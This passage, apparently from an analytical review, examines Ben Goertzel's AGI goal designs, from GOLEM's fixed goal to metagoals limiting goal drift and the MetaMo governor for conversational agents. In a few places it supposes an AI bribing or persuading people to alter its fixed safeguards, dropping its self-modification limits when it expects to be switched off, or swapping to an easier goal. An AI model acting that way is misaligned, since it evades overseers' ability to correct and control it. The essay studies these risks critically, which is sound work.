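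In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt also recommended explicit goals as a way to make AGI safer. They pointed out that people adopt and drop goals, pursue conflicting ones, and are often mistaken about what they want, and that people with a lot of power over others tend to abuse it. They therefore advised builders to depart from the human model and give a machine a more precise notion of a goal than people have. The machine should have one or more relatively stable top goals, derive subgoals from them, and spend a significant part of its activity explicitly pursuing them.

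They also advised that a machine detecting a conflict between its goals should "optimize a balance between them" and not swing wildly from one to the other. This brings the design much closer to a utility function, because a machine can't find the best balance between energy and novelty without fixing how much gain in one makes up for a given loss in the other.

Goertzel's safety argument also relied on such goals. When he told Muehlhauser about his exchange with Salamon, he said that instead of a random mind he wanted to build one with a roughly human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, which would tend to choose actions based on those goals more rationally than humans do. People would then raise it with care and bring it into society. He stressed this rationality when discussing whether OpenCog would be dangerous, but when discussing whether a superintelligence would fill the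 universe with Mickey Mouse, he stressed that no real mind is strictly driven by its goals.

GOLEM makes the contradiction look worse, because its Metaprogram picks the program with the maximum expected achievement of a fixed goal. In January 2012 Goertzel told Muehlhauser that GOLEM was his best attempt to describe how he would ideally create an AI if computing power were no obstacle. At the time he was also telling him that people should look for an alternative to understanding intelligence as optimization. If his ideal AI is built around a component that chooses by expected goal achievement, his objection to maximizers seems to be only that they need too much computing power.

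Three years later, he wrote that people should stop asking how to build an AGI that would provably keep its initial goals forever. The year before, he had published GOLEM, which was intended partly to make such a proof possible.

### The case for consistency

Goertzel could reply that the designs didn't contradict his scepticism, because it was about a later stage in the life of an AI. He said that a mind vastly more intelligent than a human being probably wouldn't be well described by explicit goals, and he was thinking of his "AGI descendants 1000 years from now". He never said that a young AGI couldn't or shouldn't have such goals. In the 2015 review he compared an AGI's first goals to scaffolding, which it would use to reach later stages and then leave behind.

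Goertzel also claimed that when OpenCog operates in a complicated world, its formal goals only guide it and don't "rigorously" drive it. Other processes run at the same time and can help redefine the goals. The design documents partly support this. Goertzel and Pitt said that the "significant" share of activity devoted to explicit goals need not be 100 per cent, and that OpenCog would combine it with spontaneous activity. They thought it might be too strict to require every action to serve a goal, especially when the system had no idea how to achieve the goal.

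They added that the system could check that its spontaneous behaviour wasn't likely to harm the rest of its goals. If it did this every time, its goals would constrain everything it did, including actions they hadn't prompted. That is still some way from maximization, because the check would rule out actions likely to do harm without choosing among the others.

OpenCog's top-level goals of keeping a quantity within a range also give Goertzel some defence, since a robot whose needs are satisfied has no use for more energy or company for the time being. These goals are the part of OpenCog that looks least like a dangerous maximizer, but they were partly a stopgap, which weakens the defence. Goertzel and Pitt described the goals of their virtual robots as somewhat simplistic and said they were using them for early tests. They hadn't chosen demands such as affiliation, the desire for the company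 and attention of others, in order to make the robots friendly. They said that one way to make goals stable was to embed them in a network of related concepts, instead of using a "simplistic" rule that some variable must stay above a threshold.

Embedding goals in a network of concepts gives Goertzel a better defence. Goertzel and Pitt wanted one of the top goals to be understanding the others better. A machine told to help people might begin by fetching what they ask for, and later learn that some requests come from tiredness or fear. Its list of goals would be the same, but what it was trying to do would have changed. No fixed utility function over simple outcomes, such as how many requests it had met, would fit its behaviour before and after. A function over something deeper, such as how well people's lives went, might fit, but an observer couldn't have worked it out from the machine's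 early behaviour.

Finally, GOLEM was an optional wrapper that nobody had built. Goertzel said he didn't know whether anyone could ever build it, and his practical work was on OpenCog, which didn't need it. GOLEM can even be taken as a sign that his scepticism was sincere, because an outer program to hold the goal in place would be unnecessary if intelligent systems naturally became maximizers that guarded their goals, as Omohundro expected.

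### Where the charge of contradiction holds

A machine may contain a utility function, behave as though it had one, or be predictable from one. The three designs differ in which of these are true of them.

| Design | Does the program contain a utility function? | Does some utility function describe its choices? | Would that help to predict what it does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novamente | No, it has several goals with different amounts of importance | Perhaps for a while, until drift or blending changes its goals | Possibly over a month, hardly over a minute |
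| OpenCogPrime | No, although Pleasure combines several goals into one number | Roughly, if the function can depend on the machine's present needs | Possibly for simple tasks it has learned well, but nobody tested this |
| GOLEM | Yes, the Goal Evaluator scores possible futures | Yes for its choice of programs, given the Predictor's forecasts | Only if the Predictor is accurate, and nobody built it |

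For Novamente and OpenCogPrime, the charge that Goertzel built what he said couldn't work mostly fails. He said that goals would be a rough guide to the behaviour of real intelligent systems, and he designed systems that fit this description. For GOLEM, the charge holds for the choice of programs, which was made by maximization. But the program that the Metaprogram chose could itself be a self-organizing mind as disorderly as OpenCog, with spontaneous activity and no utility function of its own. An observer who knew the Goal Evaluator could predict roughly which kinds of program would survive, but not what the current one would do next.

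The designs fit much less well with Goertzel's doubt that goals and intelligence are independent. GOLEM keeps the Goal Evaluator separate from the Searcher and the Predictor, so a builder could replace a goal about tomato plants with one about paperclips without changing the rest. OpenCog's developers chose its top-level goals by hand, and its inference and attention systems would work the same way with other goals. Goertzel could answer that such a machine would lose a silly goal as it grew more intelligent, but GOLEM is meant to stop a machine from losing its goal, whatever the cause.

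His defence of open-source development raises a similar problem. In 2015 Goertzel acknowledged that people with bad aims could copy OpenCog's code and use it to develop "killer robots or evil superintelligence". He thought this unlikely, because terrorists and dictators would be slower than the rest of the world's programmers. The Interdependency Thesis might lead one to expect a different reason, that the machine would be too intelligent to accept an evil goal, but he didn't give it. He could consistently believe that a superintelligence might have an evil human goal but not the goal of filling the universe with Mickey Mouse, because the evil goal is less strange. The thesis would then offer little protection against the goals that people are most likely to give a machine on purpose.

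Goertzel's reasons for thinking OpenCog would be safe also conflict with each other. In 2012 he relied on friendly goals that the machine would follow more rationally than people follow theirs. By 2015 he expected superintelligent machines to leave their explicit goals behind. If they do, choosing those goals carefully protects people only during the early stages, when the machine is least dangerous. Goertzel answered that builders should make AGIs that are cooperative by nature, since a cooperative system stays open to feedback and is less likely to end up with a grotesque interpretation of its first goals. That may be true, but he didn't explain why a tendency to cooperate would last if explicit goals didn't. At the end of his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he said he could fully argue only that OpenCog might plausibly turn out benevolent if people raised it properly. He considered the rest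 intuition, and thought the same was true of the other side.

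## Later designs in which goals may change, 2020 to 2026

Goertzel designed GOLEM to keep a machine's goal fixed. In 2020 he considered the opposite case, a machine whose goal requires it to keep improving that goal. His later designs also let goals change and are meant to control how fast they do.

### A goal that includes its own improvement

Goertzel imagined a goal, G, that requires the machine to achieve some good end, create an improved goal G1 in the same spirit as G, and fulfil G1. His example of a good end was a world in which all sentient beings have plenty of growth, joy and choice. G1 in turn requires the machine to create G2, and so on. Part of the spirit of G is that later goals should preserve it, so in principle the machine should never stray far. But Goertzel still worried, as he had in 2002, that small errors could accumulate.

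Goertzel required each improved goal to consist of the old one combined with something new. Adding something to a finite goal always changes it, but an infinite goal can stay the same, just as adding another 1 to the front of an endless row of 1s gives the same row. He therefore asked whether the finite goals approach an infinite goal that improvement leaves unchanged. He represented goals as hypersets, turned each hyperset's structure into fractal pictures in many different ways, and measured closeness by how much information separates one goal's pictures from another's. He thought it plausible that the series converges by this measure, but he didn't prove it.

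He compared the series to the Koch snowflake, a fractal that grows as one adds ever smaller triangles to the sides of a triangle. The first few shapes look different from each other, but the hundredth is almost the same as the next. He tentatively concluded that once many rounds of self-improvement had produced a very powerful mind, further rounds might hardly change the spirit of its goal. A machine with human-like goals would probably be near the start of the series, and he knew of no reason to expect its goals to stay the same.

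The snowflake converges because the triangles shrink quickly enough. Goertzel's definition of improvement doesn't require additions to the goals to shrink, so the hundredth could be as large as the first. Even if the changes do shrink, the goals may not converge. If successive changes measure 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, each goal becomes almost identical to the one before, but the total change grows without limit. The measure also compares the structure of goals rather than their consequences. Two goals could have almost the same structure but differ in the small part that determines whether animals count as sentient.

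The conclusion about very powerful minds needs another assumption, because the formal model counts goal revisions and doesn't measure intelligence. A fairly stupid machine could have revised its goal more times than a brilliant new one. Goertzel had in mind machines that become more intelligent as they revise their goals, but the model doesn't show that intelligence increases with revision. His conclusion about human-like goals is safer, because he claims only to have found no grounds for confidence.

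One reader pointed out that a machine could faithfully preserve a vague goal and still do something terrible. For example, a machine meant to protect humanity might decide that resources were scarce and kill a third of the population to save the rest.

### Metagoals and the pace of change

In his 2024 paper on metagoals, Goertzel gave the machine explicit rules for how its goals may change. A metagoal is a goal about the machine's other goals. A goal-stability metagoal directs the machine to keep those other goals nearly the same, while a "moderated goal evolution" metagoal lets them keep changing at a modest pace.

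Goertzel now rejected making part of an advanced machine unchangeable, as in the fixed version of GOLEM. He expected the adaptable parts to find ways around the fixed ones, and thought the machine might persuade or bribe someone to alter them. He also doubted that AIs could guard one another reliably, because the guards would need good motives too. He preferred to make careful goal management one of the machine's own goals.

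The simplest goal-stability metagoal requires each change to be smaller than the last by a fixed factor. If d measures the distance between two goals, the rule is:

d(next goal, present goal) < c × d(present goal, previous goal), where c is less than 1

Suppose a machine's goals change by 8, then 4, then 2, then 1, and the changes keep halving. Their total is 15 after four changes and never reaches 16. This sequence satisfies the rule for any c between one half and 1. In general, the total stays below the first change divided by 1 − c, so with c at 0.9 and a first change of 8, the limit is 80. The fixed factor rules out the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on, because each change eventually becomes almost as large as the last.

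But the rule doesn't limit the first change. A machine that starts with a change of 800 could move almost 1,600 from its original goal even if each change is half the size of the one before. Taken literally, the rule also fails once a goal stops changing, because the next change would have to be less than zero. Replacing "less than" with "at most" would fix this, but a goal that stayed the same even once could never change again.

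Goertzel listed seven reasons a real machine might fail to produce a series like 8, 4, 2, 1. Its measure of distance might miss differences that matter. It might put too little effort into the metagoal, since it spends most of its time on its ordinary goals. Outside disturbances might be too strong, or a rare catastrophe might cause one enormous change. The machine's behaviour might jump abruptly, or it might switch between several stable sets of goals. Its self-modifications might also gradually weaken the metagoal.

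Goertzel expected that, even if nothing went badly wrong, disturbances would keep the goals fluctuating slightly, so the changes would not shrink to zero. The total change would then no longer have a limit. For example, a change of 0.1 in the same direction in each of 1,000 periods would move a goal by 100.

### What the fixed-point theorems establish

Goertzel supported this metagoal with the contraction mapping theorem, which Ikle’ and colleagues had also used for ECAN. He described the machine by a probability distribution over its possible states, including its goals, and a process F that turns one period's distribution into the next. If F always brought any two distributions closer by a fixed proportion, the machine would approach the same fixed distribution wherever it started.

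The metagoal doesn't guarantee this. For example, two robots could start with goals 100 apart and each change its goal by 8, then 4, 2, 1 and so on. Both would obey the metagoal, but even if their goals moved straight towards each other, they would cover less than 32 in total and stay more than 68 apart.

It may be fortunate that the theorem doesn't apply. If it did, a robot that began by caring for tomato plants and one that began by making paperclips would eventually have the same distribution of goals, whatever their programmers had chosen. The metagoal is closer to what a programmer would want, because it limits how far each robot's goals move from its original ones.

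A distribution over goals can also stay fixed while the goal itself keeps changing. A robot that tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to help Anna or ignore her has the same distribution every day, but its goal can change from one day to the next.

Goertzel considered versions in which the machine may also revise the metagoal and the measure of distance. Each of these must change by less and less too. The machine compares successive changes using its present measure, so it can't meet this requirement just by halving every distance. But it could adopt a measure that gives less weight to some part of the goal, such as the welfare of animals, and then change that part more freely. Goertzel dealt with this by assuming that the changes also shrink under a hypothetical fixed outer measure that the machine doesn't use.

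### Letting goals evolve at a measured pace

In moderated goal evolution, the machine estimates how much its goals could plausibly have varied over a period and brings this figure closer to a target. If the target is 5 and successive estimates are 21, 13, 9 and 7, the gap shrinks from 16 to 8, 4 and 2. The target governs the rate of change, so the goals can keep changing indefinitely. At 5 units a year in the same direction, they would move 100 units in 20 years. The rule would also push a machine whose goals varied by only 1 to let them vary more, because it reduces the distance from the target in either direction.

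Goertzel thought a step-by-step rule might eventually become too restrictive, so he proposed a second rule for minds with enough computing power to simulate many variants of themselves. The second rule limits each change in the goals to a fixed size, k, and has the machine search for modifications that keep its overall behaviour stable. Goertzel based it on Schauder's theorem, which extends a theorem by Brouwer to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. Roughly, if a process is continuous, so that small differences have small effects, and always stays within a suitably bounded region without holes or dents, then it leaves at least one point there unchanged.

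But the process may never reach that point. For example, repeated quarter turns of a disc leave the centre in place, while every other point goes round forever. Goertzel therefore relied on the machine to search for a nearly fixed point, using machine learning to suggest where to look. He admitted that such a search would generally take a great deal of computation and that his argument was not a strict proof. He also suggested that a machine following this metagoal would have a reason to stay simple enough to understand itself, since otherwise its search would fail.

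He expected real systems to combine several metagoals. A machine might prefer gradual evolution, fall back on stability when the situation was too uncertain, and allow faster change if it had failed to achieve its goals for a long time. If it seemed unable to survive or grow under either metagoal, it could set both aside for "more adventurous self-modification".

This flexibility weakens the protection when it may matter most. A robot that found it hard to keep Anna's plants alive would have a reason to choose an easier goal, and a machine that expected people to switch it off could drop the limits on how it changes itself. Goertzel accepted that his proposals could only make some outcomes more likely and thought it foolish to expect strong control over advanced self-modifying systems. He recommended trying metagoals in existing AI systems but reported no experiments of his own.

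### Attention and goals in Hyperon

Hyperon, the rebuilt OpenCog, was one possible platform for trying designs in which goals may change. Goertzel and colleagues called CogPrime its "historical default" model of a mind, though developers can use Hyperon for other models. The plan for Hyperon keeps CogPrime's attention economy and its methods for refining subgoals and choosing actions.

Goertzel and colleagues wanted to tune how Atoms move into and out of the attentional focus so that the system would be neither obsessive nor scatterbrained. In this plan, large language models, which produce text by predicting likely continuations, are components that can help with language, memory and reasoning, but they do not replace the system's goals or its economy.

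In 2015 Goertzel still used the achievement of complex goals as a working definition of intelligence, but by 2023 he said Weinbaum's work had made him reconsider this "previous fixation". In *Open-Ended Motivations*, he credits Weinbaum with a far better attempt than Hutter's at getting to the heart of general intelligence. But he still intended Hyperon to achieve complex goals, including explicit ones.

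In October 2023, ECAN had not yet been moved to Hyperon. iCog Labs' *metta-attention* is a later repository for porting and rewriting the attention code in MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language. It includes tests, one of them for the agent that creates Hebbian links, and an experiment that uses two public databases, WordNet for word meanings and ConceptNet for everyday knowledge. The repository's introduction gives no results and doesn't mention goals. The repository is evidence that developers had written attention code for Hyperon, but not that the code directed attention towards what a goal required.

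There is even less evidence for the goal system. *OpenCog Hyperon: OpenPSI*, a contributor's personal page, describes a working port of the part of OpenPsi that models demands but gives no measurements. *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, a short forum notice, directs developers to the code for MetaMo, a newer framework.

### Needs in a conversation

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) adapts OpenPsi for conversational agents, with MetaMo as the outer layer of the design. OpenPsi's robots needed things like energy, whereas a conversational agent's needs include competence, less uncertainty, a good relationship with the user, and staying within legitimate bounds. Mikeda and Goertzel wanted the agent to keep these needs within acceptable ranges, so that it wouldn't try to "maximize nurturing forever".

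The agent first estimates how well it is meeting each need. It then calculates an urge:

urge = importance × φ(target − present level)

The function φ gives little weight to a small gap and much more to a large one. Mikeda and Goertzel call the last quantity in the formula a need "deficit", but the formula makes sense only if that quantity is the present level. Otherwise a larger deficit would produce a weaker urge.

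The needs and urges set six "modulators", which affect how the agent thinks rather than what it wants:

- Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant its state is.
- Arousal controls its speed and readiness to act.
- Dominance is its tendency to approach something or avoid it.
- Resolution level controls how much detail it considers.
- Focus controls how firmly it sticks to its current goals.
- Exteroception balances attention to the user against reflection.

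The agent then appraises the situation by working out what the user's latest message means for its needs. The order matters because the same message can lead to different appraisals. An agent with high arousal and little attention to detail might treat a vague complaint as an emergency, while a calmer one might ask what the user meant.

In one of the paper's examples, a distressed student begins a session with an agent that acts as a meditation guide. The agent's needs to care for the student and to be competent become more pressing, and its modulators enter a pattern that the designers label "concern". If its response helps, the agent records a success and becomes more likely to respond that way in similar situations. Mikeda and Goertzel call the state before the action a feeling and the assessment afterwards an emotion. They treat "concern" as a name for a pattern of numbers, and their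 argument doesn't depend on the agent experiencing anything.

### Scoring what to say or do

The agent first chooses a general action, such as showing empathy, asking a question, searching the literature or staying silent, and a language model or another tool then carries it out. For each goal an action might serve, the agent takes the geometric mean of the scores for the considerations in favour. If two considerations score 0.9 and 0.4, the result is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6, so one strong point doesn't fully make up for a weak one. The agent then reduces this figure for each objection, multiplies it by the goal's weight, and adds up the results for all the goals.

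Mikeda and Goertzel intended strong objections, especially about legitimacy or safety, to work almost like vetoes, but in the formula as printed, an objection listed under one goal reduces only that goal's part of the score. Suppose care has a weight of 0.7 and legitimacy 0.3. Action X scores 0.9 for care but faces a total objection under legitimacy, which reduces that part of its score to zero. Action Y scores 0.5 for care and 0.8 for legitimacy. X gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and Y gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59, so the agent prefers the illegitimate action. To work as a veto, the objection would have to multiply the whole score by zero.

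They also don't specify how the urges affect the goals' weights. If the weights didn't fall as the needs were met, the agent might keep comforting a user who was already content, which is the behaviour they wanted to avoid.

The agent blends two sets of preferences, a fast one based on the most urgent need and a slower one based on all the goals. For the distressed student, the fast process favours empathy alone and the slow one favours empathy followed by a breathing exercise. As an invented example, the fast process might give empathy alone 0.6 and the combination 0.4, while the slow process gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If the fast process has a 40 per cent share, the blended preferences are 0.42 for empathy alone and 0.58 for the combination. If greater urgency raises that share to 80 per cent, they become 0.54 and 0.46, and the agent prefers empathy alone.

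This procedure is closer to a utility calculation than OpenCogPrime's, because it scores every candidate action against all the goals at once. Mikeda and Goertzel describe the agent choosing silence because silence "maximizes overall need regulation". But the scoring formula needn't correspond to the probabilities and values of the actions' outcomes, and the procedure scores only the actions the agent has generated.

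### MetaMo as a governor

MetaMo limits how quickly the agent's goals and modulators change. For the formal framework, Mikeda and Goertzel refer to a 2025 conference paper in which Lian and Goertzel connected MetaMo with OpenPsi. MetaMo has two "overgoals": individuation, which favours safety and a continuous identity, and transcendence, which favours exploration and growth. After each cycle, the governor moves the agent only part of the way from its old state to the proposed new one:

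new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × proposed state

Stronger individuation makes α smaller, and stronger transcendence makes it larger. Suppose α is 0.16 and a cycle proposes raising the weight of pleasing the user from 20 to 70. The weight rises by 8, to 28. If later cycles keep proposing 70, it reaches about 61 after ten cycles. The governor therefore slows a repeatedly proposed change but doesn't prevent it, so a persistent user might still talk the agent into different priorities.

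MetaMo also has a stability condition. If two copies of an agent start in different states, the distance between them after one cycle should be at most c times what it was, plus a small allowance ε. If c is 0.5, ε is 1 and the copies start 16 apart, the maximum distance after each of the next three cycles is 9, 5.5 and 3.75, and it approaches 2 over later cycles. This is a sensible requirement for a state such as a bad mood, which should wear off. But MetaMo's state includes goals as well as modulators, so the condition would also make two agents with very different goals become alike, at least if they were in the same circumstances.

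The governor's formula doesn't guarantee this condition. If two similar agents propose very different new states, moving each agent part of the way toward its proposed state can still make them less similar. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledged that they had not fully connected their scoring rule to MetaMo's guarantee.

They also reported no experimental evaluation and said that they were not presenting a complete implemented system. Their examples of the meditation guide and a research assistant illustrate what the agent should do, but do not compare it with an ordinary language model. Coinlive, relaying an announcement by Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET, likewise describes MetaMo's use in a research assistant as conceptual. A basic test would be to give two agents the same language model, add needs and a governor to only one, and measure whether that agent's priorities stayed steadier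 over months of conversation.

### How these designs differ from GOLEM

| Design | What stays fixed | What may change | What the machine maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GOLEM | The Metaprogram, Tester, Goal Evaluator and structure of the records | The Operating Program, Predictor, Searcher and Memory Manager | Expected achievement of the original goal |
| Machine with metagoals | The metagoal and distance measure in the simplest version, neither in the most flexible | Goals, code and hardware | No single quantity; it pursues its current goals while limiting how they change |
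| Conversational agent with MetaMo | The sequence of stages and the scoring formula, in the version described | Goals, modulators, memories and habits | A blended score for each action it considers |

A machine with a moderated-evolution metagoal might go through a series of small changes, each within the limit, and come to accept plastic tomato plants, which a fixed GOLEM would always reject. But unlike a fixed GOLEM, it could also learn to grow cucumbers if Anna became allergic to tomatoes. A limit on the pace of change applies equally to mistakes and improvements, so the machine needs some other way to judge which changes are good.

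Goertzel's more recent writing moves further from a single fixed goal. *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems* describes Nexus-5, a hypothetical AGI that guides the world economy. It can upgrade itself now, with a 2 per cent risk of becoming unstable, or wait and accept a comparable risk that terrorists will destroy it. The upgrade would make terrorists much easier to detect, but the machine can't carry it out in stages. Goertzel proposes organizing the machine's motivation around two axes, one of which runs from individuation to self-transcendence, instead of forcing the dilemma into "a single optimization target".

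An expected-utility maximizer could treat either choice as involving a real loss. It would compare the probability and size of each loss and choose the option with the smaller expected loss. If the immediate risks were equal and the upgrade made later attacks less likely, it would probably upgrade. Nexus-5 could keep safety and growth as separate considerations indefinitely, but it would still need a rule for deciding between them, because it must either upgrade or wait.
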